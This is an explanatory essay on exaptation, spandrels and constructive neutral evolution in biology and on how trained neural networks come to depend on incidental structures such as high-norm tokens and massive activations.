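# Exaptation in trained neural networks

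## What exaptation means and how the idea applies to neural networks

In evolutionary biology, an exaptation is a trait that is useful now but arose for some other use, or for none. Feathers are the usual example. Birds use them to fly, but paleontologists have found many dinosaurs that had feathers and could not fly. The first feathers may have been just a downy fuzz that held in body heat, as Thanukos explains in *How the Adaptation Got its Start* (2009), and flight came long afterwards.

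Something similar seems to happen in artificial neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules that somebody wrote. Many networks for images cut the picture into small square patches and compute a vector, a list of numbers, for each patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) reported that in large networks of this kind about 2% of the vectors grow to roughly ten times the length of the others, mostly in blank stretches of background. Nobody designed these long vectors, and at least one such network does much worse without them, even though they look like a defect. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) switched off ten internal units that produce them, and the network's accuracy at classifying photographs fell from 71.3% to 55.6%.

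That result establishes dependence but does not explain why the vectors formed. Biologists found these two questions so easy to confuse that they adopted separate terms for them.

### Origin and current use

By the 1960s "adaptation" had two meanings. The biologist George Williams called a trait an adaptation only if natural selection had built it for the role it now plays. Walter Bock used the word for any feature that helps its bearer survive and reproduce, however it arose. Gould and Vrba (1982), in *Exaptation*, kept "adaptation" for Williams's narrow sense, proposed "aptation" for Bock's broad one, and coined "exaptation" for useful traits that selection did not build for their current role.

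They drew one of their cases from Darwin. A newborn mammal's skull bones are not yet fused, and the seams between them, called sutures, help the head through the birth canal. Darwin granted that birth might be impossible without sutures, but he declined to call them an adaptation for birth because young birds and reptiles, which only need to get out of an egg, have them too. He reasoned that sutures must come from the way skulls grow, and that mammals later took advantage of them. The sutures are an adaptation under Bock's definition but not under Williams's, though nobody disagrees about the facts.

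Gould and Vrba's scheme looks like this, with an example added to each row:

| Where the trait came from | How it got its current use | The trait is an | What it does is its | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection shaped it for the current use | Directly | adaptation | function | The very long tail feathers of male barn swallows, which attract mates |
| Selection shaped it for a different use | Co-option | exaptation | effect | Feathers, in flight |
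| Selection never shaped it directly | Co-option | exaptation | effect | Skull sutures, in mammalian birth |

Co-option is the process by which an existing structure takes on a new use. What an adaptation does is called its function, and what an exaptation does is called its effect, a distinction that ordinary speech blurs. In these terms, easing birth is an effect of the skull sutures, not their function, however vital it is.

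Biologists in 1982 already had a word for the middle row, "preadaptation", but they disliked it because it suggests that evolution prepared early feathers for future flight. Gould and Vrba thought the category in the bottom row was missing. They wrote that they would have had no reason to write the paper if every exaptation had started as an adaptation for something else.

A single organ can involve both exaptations and adaptations. In the scenario Gould and Vrba discuss, feathers arise for warmth, larger feathers on the arms then help in catching insects, and those arms are later used for flight. Each new use leads to refinements, which are adaptations in the strict sense ("secondary adaptations"). In a further stage, the black heron spreads its wings over shallow water to make shade in which it can see fish. Its wings show no modification for this compared with those of related species,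 so the wing is an exaptation for shading, while the inherited habit of spreading it is an adaptation for fishing.

Gould and Vrba did not claim that the bird story was true, but they said that finding a small, running, feathered dinosaur ancestral to birds would settle the question about flight. Thanukos describes feathered, flightless dinosaurs that come close to matching that description. Claims about origin can therefore be tested, but only with evidence from the past, which watching birds fly could not provide.

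### Spandrels

A trait can exist without selection ever having favoured it. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, called one kind of such trait a spandrel, a term from architecture. The dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel, so a dome on four arches has four of them. Mosaicists filled each with an evangelist above a man pouring water, who represents one of the four biblical rivers. Any builder who puts a dome on arches gets these spaces, wanted or not, though the mosaics fit them so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

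In biology, a spandrel is a by-product of how the whole organism is built. Gould and Lewontin's best living example is a zigzag pattern that recurs across many groups of molluscs, in the ridges, colours and minerals of their shells. In most species it seems to do nothing, and in some clams a thick covering hides the colours completely. In one flattened clam, *Corculum cardissa*, the pattern forms translucent windows in the shell, and symbiotic algae grow beneath them. The pattern is a spandrel in all these animals, but it is an exaptation only in those that have come to use it.

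Gould and Lewontin list genetic drift, along with by-products of construction, as an alternative to selection. Drift is the random change in gene frequencies that comes from sampling a finite population. When selection is weak relative to population size, drift can even fix the worse of two variants. Networks have counterparts to both by-products and drift, in their architecture and in the random numbers that training starts from.

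### The working parts of a network

The networks at issue are mostly transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models. A transformer works on tokens, which are word fragments in a language model and patches in an image model. Each token has a vector h of d numbers, and a stack of layers transforms these vectors. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which treats every token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update F and adds it, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write for the Llama family of language models:

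h ← h + F(RMSNorm(h))

The running vector is called the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever an early layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

RMSNorm is a normalization step that gives every vector the same length before a block uses it:

RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h. With d = 4, the vector (1, 5, −3, 2) becomes roughly (0.32, 1.60, −0.96, 0.64). If the first entry is 100 instead of 1, the result is roughly (2.00, 0.10, −0.06, 0.04), so one very large entry shrinks the others almost to zero.

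An attention block runs several computations side by side, called heads. For each token, a head scores the tokens available to it and turns the scores s into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

The head's output is a weighted sum of vectors computed from those tokens. The weights are positive and always sum to one, so the head must distribute the full weight among the tokens even when none of them is relevant.

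Training adjusts the weights, here in the other sense of the word: the network's stored numbers. The loss measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next, added up over the text. The gradient g of a weight w says how fast the loss rises as w rises, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step against its gradient. Most large training runs add weight decay, a steady pull towards zero. In the form that *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) gives, one step is

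w ← w − η(g + λw)

where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. If a weight makes no difference to the loss, g is zero and each step multiplies w by (1 − ηλ). With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, such a weight halves about every 6,900 steps. A weight can hold its size only where the gradient pushes back exactly as hard, at g = −λw. The pull is gentle, and since λ enters multiplied by η, its total effect depends on how the learning rate changes over the run, as *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) points out.

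Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network, for instance by setting a unit's output to zero or to its average, and measuring what changes.

### Incidental and load-bearing

The biologists' distinction carries over to neural networks. A structure in a network is *incidental* if it formed for some reason other than its own contribution to lowering the loss. It is *load-bearing* if removing it, while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, clearly worsens performance. Neither property implies the other. Whether a structure is incidental depends on how it formed, while anyone with the network can test whether it is load-bearing by removing it.

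Some structures are load-bearing and not incidental, which is what most people expect of a trained network. BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, develops attention heads that link a verb to its subject or its object. Naomi Saphra, a researcher who studies how networks change during training, reviews the evidence on them in *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg*. Cutting out these heads hurts the model more than cutting out others. The history fits too: about 20,000 steps into training the specialization rises abruptly, the loss drops sharply at the same moment, and grammatical ability follows. When Saphra and her collaborators suppressed the specialization during training, grammatical ability stayed poor. (Across 25 separately trained models, though, the degree of specialization did not predict the loss, so the case is good but not airtight.)

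A structure can also exist for a reason without the network depending on it, because another part can do the same job. Some image networks have registers, extra tokens without image content that designers add deliberately. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced the four registers of a small network with their averages, one after another. Replacing one register lowered the similarity between the network's normal and altered representations by about 0.01. Replacing a second brought the total drop to about 0.50, so a test of only one register would have wrongly suggested that registers do nothing.

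In Quanta Magazine's interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra cites neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, yet networks do better when researchers prevent them from forming. Saphra thinks they may be vestigial, like a tailbone, and left over from early training. The experiment shows that a network can do without such neurons if it never has them, but not whether a trained network could lose them safely.

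At the start of training, a network has many structures that are neither purposeful nor needed, because all its weights are random and many connect to inputs with no bearing on the answer. *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves that in certain simple networks, the weights on these irrelevant inputs shrink to zero exponentially if training uses weight decay and small enough steps.

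The remaining combination, incidental and load-bearing, sounds the strangest, but a toy network shows how little it takes. Suppose the network should return its input x unchanged, and computes

y = x + c + b

where an early layer adds c and a later layer adds b. Chance sets c = 5 and b = 0 at the start. The error is c + b, gradient descent reduces it by moving both numbers equally, and training ends at c = 2.5 and b = −2.5. Now ablate c. Every output is wrong by 2.5. Yet c never did any good, since a network with both numbers at zero has exactly the same loss. It is a leftover that another part has adjusted to. (Weight decay would slowly dissolve the pair: it shrinks both by the same factor, so their sum stays at zero all the way down.)

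The toy case also shows that a structure can be load-bearing without being useful. The offset c is load-bearing but has no function, so it is not an exaptation. An exaptation has to do something the network would otherwise lack. The long vectors in image networks are a better candidate. Removing them reduces accuracy, and Jiang and colleagues restored the full 71.3% by supplying a fixed substitute inside the attention computation, which suggests that the vectors had a specific function there. Their origin is contested. Darcet and colleagues propose that large networks learn to use spare patches to store information about the whole image. If that is why the vectors formed, they are adaptations, despite their unusual location.

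### Where the analogy with evolution holds, and where it breaks

Selection and gradient descent are closer relatives mathematically than one might expect. In a standard equation of quantitative genetics, due to Russell Lande, the change in a population's average traits is

Δz̄ = G ∇ ln W̄

where G describes the heritable variation and ∇ ln W̄ is the slope of (log) average fitness. This is gradient ascent, with G in the place of the learning rate. Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, goes further and proves that stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind that estimates the gradient from random batches of data, becomes a faithful simulation of asexual evolution once one adds noise of a particular form. He also credits *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) with an earlier equivalence between gradient descent and a class of evolutionary algorithms. These are real theorems,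 but everyday training does not add Grimmer's noise, and Adam, a widely used optimizer, fits his framework only after a change to its momentum term.

Training differs from natural selection most obviously in that it changes a single network. There is no population and no inheritance, so none of Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation among individuals, differences in survival and reproduction, and resemblance between parents and offspring) has a literal counterpart. How much this matters is debatable. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that complex adaptations need only variation, differences in how long states persist, and enough continuity to build on earlier gains. He illustrates this with a combination lock that has 23 letter wheels. At one random guess per second, hitting a given phrase takes around 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays in place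 once it is right, it takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it does not reproduce. Arthur counts neural networks among his examples.

Speed is the more serious difference for exaptation. In a population, variation arises without regard to use, and a helpful new mutation usually disappears. Gould and Lewontin give its chance of spreading as 2s, where s is its advantage, so a mutation with a 1% advantage fails 98 times out of 100. Gradient descent instead computes a direction of change for every weight at once. Suppose a by-product of size h appears in the network and a later layer adds v·h to the output, where v is a weight. The gradient on v is then h times the gradient on the output. If changing the output in that way would lower the loss, v starts to move at the next step, and a larger h moves it faster unless a normalization step in between evens out the sizes.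 Co-option can therefore begin within a few steps, while it might take an animal lineage thousands of generations.

The same gradient also updates the weights that produce the by-product. As soon as a later layer uses the by-product, training starts to reshape it for that use, so what Gould and Vrba called secondary adaptation begins almost immediately. Philosophers of biology disagree about when secondary adaptation turns an exaptation into an adaptation, and in a network the period before it begins may be too short to catch between two saved copies of the weights. Unlike paleontologists, researchers can save copies more often or run the training again from a different random start.

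## How organisms come to depend on traits that were never selected

Biologists cannot rerun an animal lineage from a different starting point, so they study how by-products become indispensable by simulating evolution, rebuilding extinct proteins or inducing the process in yeast. Their results point to two separate ways this can happen.

One route is co-option, in which a trait that selection never favoured turns out to be useful, like the skull sutures of mammals. The other is entrenchment, in which the trait never improves anything, but the rest of the organism changes around it until the organism cannot manage without it. The offset c in the toy network is also entrenched in this sense, because a later layer came to cancel it. The two routes are easy to confuse because the organism suffers in both cases if it loses the trait.

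### How many unselected abilities a metabolism has

Feathers show that co-option happens, but not how often organisms have traits available to co-opt. In *A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems*, Barve and Wagner (2013) studied metabolism, the network of chemical reactions in a cell, because they could count such traits there. To live on a single source of carbon such as glucose, a cell must make from it all the basic molecules it needs for growth. Barve and Wagner asked which other carbon sources a network can live on if the only requirement is that it can live on glucose.

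They used a random walk to answer this. They used databases to compile a list of 5,906 reactions known from various organisms, and started with a network of the 1,397 in a model of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Each step added a random reaction from the list and deleted a random one from the network. If the network could no longer sustain life on glucose, they put the deleted reaction back and tried deleting another. After 5,000 swaps, the network no longer resembled *E. coli*'s. They saved a network at every 5,000th swap until they had 500.

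To test whether a network can live on a food, they used flux balance analysis, which looks for reaction rates at which the cell makes every internal substance exactly as fast as it uses it up:

S v = 0, with a ≤ v ≤ b

Here v lists the reaction rates, a and b are their lower and upper limits, and S records how many molecules of each substance each reaction makes or consumes. A network counts as viable if some solution yields all 63 molecules that Barve and Wagner treated as essential for growth.

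Of the 500 networks, 96% could also live on at least one of 49 other carbon sources, although the sampling had never tested for any of them. The average was 4.86 extra sources, and 37.4% of the networks could use six or more. Glucose is not special in this respect. Barve and Wagner repeated the procedure for all 50 sources, and the average number of extras ranged from 0.1 for deoxyadenosine to 9.75 for acetate. (The abstract's figure of "up to 44" extra sources for glucose seems to pool the whole sample. A single network with 44 would lie almost 14 standard deviations above the mean.)

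Unselected abilities arise partly because many foods are also intermediates that cells make when they turn other foods into the molecules they need. A cell that turns glucose into an intermediate and builds on from there can often start from the intermediate instead. A network that could live on one food was more likely to be able to live on another if fewer reactions separated the two, but the correlation with the number of reactions was only −0.42, because metabolism has many routes that bypass any given intermediate. Networks with more reactions had more unselected abilities.

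There therefore seems to be plenty of material for co-option, at least in this system. Barve and Wagner call the extra abilities *potential* exaptations because organisms may never use them. The ability to live on acetate, for example, matters only to a cell that encounters acetate when it has nothing better to eat. The simulation also lets every food into the cell, whereas a real cell needs a transporter to bring it in. Barve and Wagner concede that missing transporters would lower their numbers, though most transporters in *E. coli* can carry several kinds of molecule. Mutations also eventually destroy the genes for unused reactions, although Barve and Wagner note that this could take tens of thousands of years. Researchers consulted by Quanta Magazine (2013) called the work an initial step towards measuring how much exaptation contributes.

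There is less evidence about the later use of such traits. Barve and Wagner cite a laboratory experiment that selected the bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* for better growth on one sugar, xylose. The resulting strains could use a second sugar, arabinose, just as efficiently, though their ancestors could not use it at all. This ability arose without being selected, but it was not yet useful. *Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* (2016) models how one use might lead to another. It covers 538 pairs of reactions that a network needs together to grow in some environment. In 40% of the pairs, one reaction alone was enough for growth in some other environment. A lineage could acquire that reaction in the other environment and later need only its partner. This result also comes from a simulation, and nobody has measured how often the process actually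 happens.

### Dependence without benefit

A trait can become entrenched without later acquiring a use. The standard account is constructive neutral evolution, which Stoltzfus (1999) set out as a general scheme in *On the possibility of constructive neutral evolution*. In this process, the number of parts an organism needs increases ("constructive") without selection driving the change ("neutral"). Two variants of a gene are effectively neutral if their difference in fitness is much smaller than 1/Nₑ, where Nₑ is the effective population size. For an effective population size of 10,000, that means well below 0.01%. Genetic drift then determines which variant spreads.

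One of Stoltzfus's cases comes from the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. Some of its genes contain introns, stretches that the cell has to cut out of the RNA copy before it can use the message. Certain introns fold into a shape that cuts itself out. In *Neurospora*, though, some introns of this type need help from CYT18, an enzyme with an unrelated job in making proteins. Stoltzfus follows a suggestion by Lambowitz and Perlman about how this came about:

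1. By chance, the enzyme sticks to the intron and steadies its fold. The intron already works, so nothing improves.
2. A mutation weakens the fold. On its own this would be harmful and selection would remove it, but the enzyme now masks the damage, so the mutation can spread by drift.
3. The intron can no longer cut itself out without the enzyme. From now on selection removes any mutation that loosens the enzyme's grip.

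Stoltzfus calls what exists after step 1 "excess capacity". Such chance interactions are plausible, since several *E. coli* proteins help introns from a virus cut themselves out in a test tube, although *E. coli* generally has no introns of that kind.

In this account, the remedy exists before the harm, so fitness need not fall noticeably at any stage, and it does not rise either. Gray and colleagues (2010) stressed this order and called it "pre-suppression", as Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues (2021) recount in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later*. In a more familiar account, damage comes first, and selection then favours a repair because it benefits the damaged organism.

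The difference between benefit and dependence is easiest to see in a table of the four possible combinations:

| | Enzyme does not bind | Enzyme binds |
|---|---|---|
| Intron intact | works | works |
| Intron damaged | fails | works |

The lineage starts at the top left, moves to the top right and then down to the bottom right, never passing through the combination that fails. The two entries in the top row are equal, so the enzyme's binding gave no benefit when it appeared. The organism depends on the binding now, because the entries in the bottom row are as different as they could be. A geneticist who knocks out the binding today sees only the bottom row. The knockout can be lethal even though the binding never made any organism in the lineage fitter than its ancestors.

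Mutation could in principle repair the intron and end the lineage's dependence, so the dependence lasts only if further damage is more likely than repair. Stoltzfus works out the odds for trypanosomes, single-celled parasites in which some genes lack letters that the finished message needs. The cell inserts the missing letters into the RNA copy at thousands of places, using short "guide" RNAs as templates. Stoltzfus argues that the guides must have existed before the genes lost these letters, because a guide starts out as a copy of part of the gene, and a copy of an already damaged gene would lack the same letters.

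Suppose one guide covers n places where a letter could go missing, and deletions are r times as common as insertions. Once one letter is gone, only an insertion at that place can restore it, but a deletion at any of the other n − 1 places causes a second loss, so a second loss is r(n − 1) times as likely as a repair. With r = 4 and n = 12, at the low end of the ranges that Stoltzfus considers, it is 44 times as likely. In the long run each letter is present with probability 1/(r + 1), so the chance that the whole stretch is intact is (r + 1)⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 240 million. Each step can go either way, but the lineage drifts away from the simple state because there are many more complicated states than simple ones.

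### A third part in the yeast proton pump

Testing such a history requires an organism from the top row of the table, and usually none survives. Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues (2012) got around this in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* by rebuilding ancient proteins. They studied a pump that keeps some compartments of the cell acidic by moving protons across membranes. The pump includes a rotating ring of proteins. In animals and most other organisms whose cells have a nucleus, the ring contains two kinds of protein, Vma3 and Vma16. Fungi have a third, Vma11, and their pump fails if any of the three is missing. The genes for Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that duplicated before the last common ancestor of all fungi, which lived around 800 million years ago.

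Finnigan and colleagues used 139 present-day sequences to infer the most probable sequences of the protein just before that duplication and of its two descendants in the ancestor of fungi. They then synthesized the genes and put them into baker's yeast that lacked its own versions. Yeast without a working ring grows on ordinary medium but not on high-calcium medium, so growth on the latter shows whether the ring works.

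The protein from before the duplication rescued yeast that lacked either Vma3 or Vma11, and partly rescued yeast that lacked both. Together with an equally ancient Vma16, it rescued yeast that had lost all three parts of the ring. Its descendants, the ancient Vma3 and Vma11, could each replace only the modern protein of the same name.

The ancient Vma3 and Vma11 had lost different abilities. Each protein in the ring has to fit the neighbours on both sides. Finnigan and colleagues fused the ancient proteins to Vma16 in fixed positions and found that the original protein worked on either side of it. The ancient Vma3 worked on only one side and the ancient Vma11 only on the other, so neither could close the ring alone. One descendant had gained 25 amino acid changes and the other 31, but a single change from each lineage recreated most of the effect. Swapping valine for phenylalanine at position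 15 left the original protein unable to stand in for Vma3. Swapping methionine for isoleucine at position 22 greatly reduced its ability to stand in for Vma11.

The rebuilt ring suggests that Vma11 gives the pump no new ability, since the same pump did the same job with two kinds of protein before the duplication. Someone who only saw modern yeast die on calcium without Vma11 would naturally conclude the opposite. *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology*, a 2022 review, uses Stoltzfus's scheme to describe this kind of "accidental dependency", in which a part becomes essential because an older part has decayed.

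Vma11 may still have brought a benefit. Finnigan and colleagues allow that specialization may have raised fitness, though they found no evidence of a new function in large genetic screens. The change at position 15 also made the protein better at standing in for Vma11, so it did more than damage the protein. And measuring growth on a plate would not reveal an advantage of a tenth of a percent, which is far more than selection needs to act on in any large population. The experiment does establish that two ordinary, damaging mutations are enough to make a third part necessary, even without a new function. Something similar may have happened repeatedly. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* (2020) reports at least eight other duplications that resemble this one.

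### Protein pairs that can no longer separate

The loss of two specific contacts might be peculiar to one pump, but in 2020 Georg Hochberg, Joseph Thornton and colleagues proposed a much more general process that entrenches binding between proteins, which they named the hydrophobic ratchet. Newswise's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) describes their argument. Some amino acids are hydrophobic, which means that, like oil, they do not mix with water. A protein normally folds with these on the inside. If a mutation puts one on the surface, the protein folds badly, and selection removes the mutation. But once two copies of a protein pair up, the surfaces where they touch no longer face the water. Hydrophobic amino acids can then build up there without selection removing them, and they would all be exposed to water if the pair separated.

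Their main case was a family of steroid hormone receptors that have worked in pairs for about 450 million years. They rebuilt the ancient receptors and found that pairing made no difference to how they functioned. Later mutations at the interface, where the two receptors meet, were tolerable in a pair but would have harmed a single receptor, so the lineage could not return to single receptors. The team then compared hundreds of paired proteins with related single ones. In the vast majority of pairs, the interface had become so hydrophobic that the pairing was deeply entrenched.

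The receptors are much stronger evidence for dependence without benefit than the survey is, because the receptor experiment covers both rows of the table and the survey covers only the bottom one. The survey shows that separation would now be harmful, but that would be equally true of pairs that formed because pairing was useful. Hochberg himself noted that the ratchet entrenches useful complexes along with useless ones.

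Later work supports the ratchet but gives selection a larger role. *An Assessment of Quaternary Structure Functionality in Homomer Protein Complexes* (2023) concludes that assembly probably adds nothing to the biochemical function of a significant fraction of proteins that assemble from identical copies. Yet the amino acids at the interfaces evolve in step with one another, and some that mutation often produces, such as cysteine, are rarer there than mutation alone would make them. Selection evidently still removes some changes there. *Cellular location shapes quaternary structure of enzymes* (2024) tests the prediction that single proteins should mostly descend from single ancestors if pairs seldom evolve back into single proteins. Proteins that work outside the cell seem to fit this prediction, though only about 35 to 40 family trees were suitable for the test.

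### How easily dependence forms and how long it lasts

A more direct test is to start from a modern protein and see how many ways this dependence can arise. *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition* (Chou, Houghton and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of one such test, reported in *Compensatory mutations potentiate constructive neutral evolution by gene duplication* (Després, Dubé and colleagues, 2024). Després, Dubé and colleagues used a yeast enzyme that works as a pair of identical copies. They tried nearly every possible change of a single amino acid and kept those that destroyed the enzyme's activity. They then crossed yeast strains so that each cell had two differently broken versions, and selected the cells in which the enzyme worked again.

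At least 207 combinations did. In the most closely studied one, one version has a defect in its active site, where the reaction takes place. The other version has an intact active site but disables its partner's. Two copies of either version are useless, but a mixed pair has one working active site. None of the mixed pairs outperformed the original enzyme, and a cell that loses either gene has no working enzyme.

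Lineages may not often take these many routes to dependence. Chou and colleagues point out that the gene for this enzyme has duplicated several times in nature, but the two copies have not come to need each other in any known yeast. A spare copy is more likely to decay before the other comes to depend on it. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* reports such decay in a gene with two copies, one of which was quickly inactivated by mutations. In Stoltzfus's earlier simulations, only about 10–30% of duplicate pairs became permanent, which suggested that mutual dependence is the less common outcome.

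Time does not guarantee entrenchment either. *Entrenchment and contingency in neutral protein evolution with epistasis* simulates neutral change in a single protein until it differs from its ancestor in about 52 places on average, then reverts the changes one at a time. The average effect of a reversion was close to zero, and about as many reversions helped as hurt. Schmelkin, Chung and colleagues (2026) state the same conclusion in their title, *Epistasis plays a limited role in driving entrenchment during neutral protein evolution*. (Epistasis means that the effect of one mutation depends on others.) These simulations count against the idea that everything old in an organism gradually becomes indispensable, but they concern changes within one protein, whereas the ratchet concerns a partner that shields a surface or masks a defect.

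If one mutation can create a dependence, one reversion might end it, so it is puzzling that some dependences last so long. Rubisco, the enzyme that plants use to capture carbon dioxide, is an extreme case. Its most common form has eight large subunits, which carry out the reaction, and eight small ones that take no direct part in it. This form has needed the small subunits for over two billion years, although older forms work without them. In *Layered entrenchment maintains essentiality in the evolution of Form I Rubisco complexes*, Schulz, Zarzycki and colleagues (2024) used reconstructions of the enzyme from before and after the small subunit arrived to investigate why the dependence has lasted.

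A single historical mutation is enough to make the older enzyme clump into insoluble fibres whenever the small subunit is missing. Reversing this dependence is much harder. When the researchers reverted 14 positions in the younger enzyme to their earlier state, it stayed dissolved without the small subunit but did not work. Two more reversions restored only about 25% of its activity. The enzyme depends on the small subunit in several ways, so a lineage that loses one dependence still has the others.

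In one of the deeper layers, replacing a certain leucine with isoleucine cut the older enzyme's activity to about 40% when the small subunit was absent, but reduced it by only 13% when the subunit was present. The subunit masked much of the mutation's effect, so a population might tolerate a change that would otherwise have been disastrous.

Rubisco also shows that entrenchment and benefit can occur together. When Schulz and colleagues undid this mutation and one other in the younger enzyme, its activity *with* the small subunit fell slightly, so the two mutations may have become useful in the presence of the subunit that made them tolerable. Schulz and colleagues consider this circumstantial evidence that a new part can make otherwise inaccessible improvements possible. Removing the small subunit today would both take away any such improvement and expose the accumulated damage, and one could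 not tell from the loss of activity alone how much was due to each.

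## How a network comes to rely on an accident of training

A network can come to depend on an accident in four stages. First, chance or the network's design produces a signal that is nearly the same for every input. Later weights then start to use the signal because doing so lowers the loss. Changing the signal would now raise the loss, so training begins to preserve it. Meanwhile, other parts that could have done the same job stop growing or fade. The first two stages can take only a handful of training steps, which simple arithmetic can explain.

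### A worked example

Suppose a network should output 2x + 3, where x averages zero, and that it computes

y = vx + wa + b

Training adjusts v, w and b. The number a = 10 is the accident, a constant that an earlier layer happens to produce whatever the input is. The bias b is what a designer would have intended to supply the 3. Both w and b start at zero. Because x averages zero, the mean squared error splits into two parts:

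L = (v − 2)² · Var(x) + (wa + b − 3)²

Training corrects v independently, so only the second part matters here. Write e for wa + b − 3, the error in the constant. The gradient is 2ea for w and 2e for b, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes w by −2ηea and b by −2ηe. The output contains w multiplied by a, so the contribution wa changes by −2ηea². The two contributions therefore grow in the ratio a² : 1, here 100 : 1, until they add up to 3:

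wa = 3 · 100/101 ≈ 2.97 and b = 3/101 ≈ 0.03

A larger accident, a, speeds up training in two ways. It gives w a larger gradient, and it makes each change in w affect the output more. With η = 0.001, 90% of the error disappears in about ten steps, while b alone would need about 1,150. The bias barely changes because the error is soon gone. The accident only speeds up training, since the finished network is no more accurate than one with b = 3 and w = 0.

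Here is what happens to the trained network if someone now changes a:

| Change | Constant part of the output | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
| Set a to zero | 0.03 | 8.82 |
| Set a to its mean, 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Set a to zero and raise b to 3 | 3 | 0 |

The network depends on the accident, since removing it ruins the output. But the network needs only the constant 3, no matter which part supplies it.

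Most large transformers train with Adam or a close relative, which sizes its steps differently. Adam divides each weight's average recent gradient by the typical size of that gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the result is close to 1 however small the gradient is, so in an idealized Adam every weight moves by the same amount per step. w and b therefore grow equally fast, and their contributions grow in a ratio of 10 to 1. The accident supplies 2.73 and the bias 0.27, and setting a to zero raises the loss by 7.44. Adam reduces the advantage of a large signal in this example, but the network still relies mostly on the accident.

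The third stage concerns a itself. While w = 0, a can take any value without affecting the output, and no gradient acts on it. After training, shifting a by δ shifts the output by wδ and raises the error by w²δ². With w ≈ 0.297, a shift of 1 raises the error by 0.09, and a shift of 10, which removes a, raises it by the 8.82 in the table. These increases come entirely from the change in w, since a is the same as it was before training.

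Weight decay makes the difference clearer. Suppose that training can also change a, and that a small decay shrinks a, w and b alike. If w stayed at zero, a would shrink to zero. If w can learn, plain gradient descent eventually settles near wa = 2 and b = 1, with a and w both close to 1.41. Decay of this kind favours small sums of squares, and this solution has a sum of 5, compared with 9 for b = 3 alone. The accident loses six-sevenths of its size but still supplies two-thirds of the constant. If the designer exempts biases from decay, however, b slowly grows until it supplies the whole constant. How long an accident lasts can therefore depend on an unrelated setting.

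### One word's starting value

Larry Dial traced a similar process in a real language model in *Finding the uncertainty vector in GPT2-scale transformers*. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2, and its residual stream has 768 coordinates, or channels. The model has no output bias. Such a bias would be useful because it can directly store each token's overall frequency, which is the best estimate of that token's probability when the model has no information from the context.

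Each token's vector starts with random values. The token for "the" happened to get −3.72 in channel 275, the most extreme of its 768 values. Since "the" makes up 3.4% of the training text, this one number helped to make channel 275 one of the most lopsided in the model, with an average of −0.22 over the text. The accident then spread quickly:

1. At the first step, only the output weights could learn. Tokens that often follow "the" got a lower output weight on channel 275, and most others got a higher one. The tokens with lower weights included many of the most common ones.
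2. At the second step, the feed-forward blocks began to learn. Pushing channel 275 down now made common tokens more probable, which is usually an improvement, and the channel moved down for 98% of inputs.
3. The first step then repeated itself, except that almost every token now had the strongly negative value that had been peculiar to "the".

By step 600, a vector lying entirely along channel 275 produced roughly the overall token frequencies. The channel acted as the missing bias, with some help from channels 573 and 360. Unlike a fixed bias, it could also change with context. Neurons could push it further down when the context was ambiguous and back up when the next token was clear, so it came to indicate how uncertain the prediction was. This looks like what biologists call secondary adaptation, and it began within a few hundred steps.

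Dial also built a toy model with two channels, one of which started at 10. The output weights on that channel learned the frequencies of the data, and those on the other stayed at zero, for the same reason as in the worked example. For the language model, the evidence is the order of events in a single run. A stronger test would be to change the starting value for "the", retrain, and see whether another channel takes over.

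### Role and carrier

We can describe what the model acquired in Dial's finding by its *role* or its *carrier*. The role is the job done in the network, which here is storing token frequencies. The carrier is the particular channel, token or neuron that happens to do that job, which here is the strongly negative channel 275.

Suppose the worked example has a second accident, so that one channel supplies a constant 10 and another a constant 5. Under plain gradient descent they end up contributing 2.38 and 0.60, with 0.02 left for the bias. If chance had swapped the two starting values, the contributions would swap as well and the loss would be the same. The starting values therefore determine which channel carries how much of the role set by the task. Training the same network from different random starts should produce the same role, carried by different channels.

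McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found this pattern in language models. A massive activation is a single coordinate, or channel, of the residual stream that is hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical, usually at the first token of a text. It occurs with an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of attention whatever its content. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m, an open model with 410 million weights, that differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The versions had none of their three largest channels at the sink token in common: these were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third.

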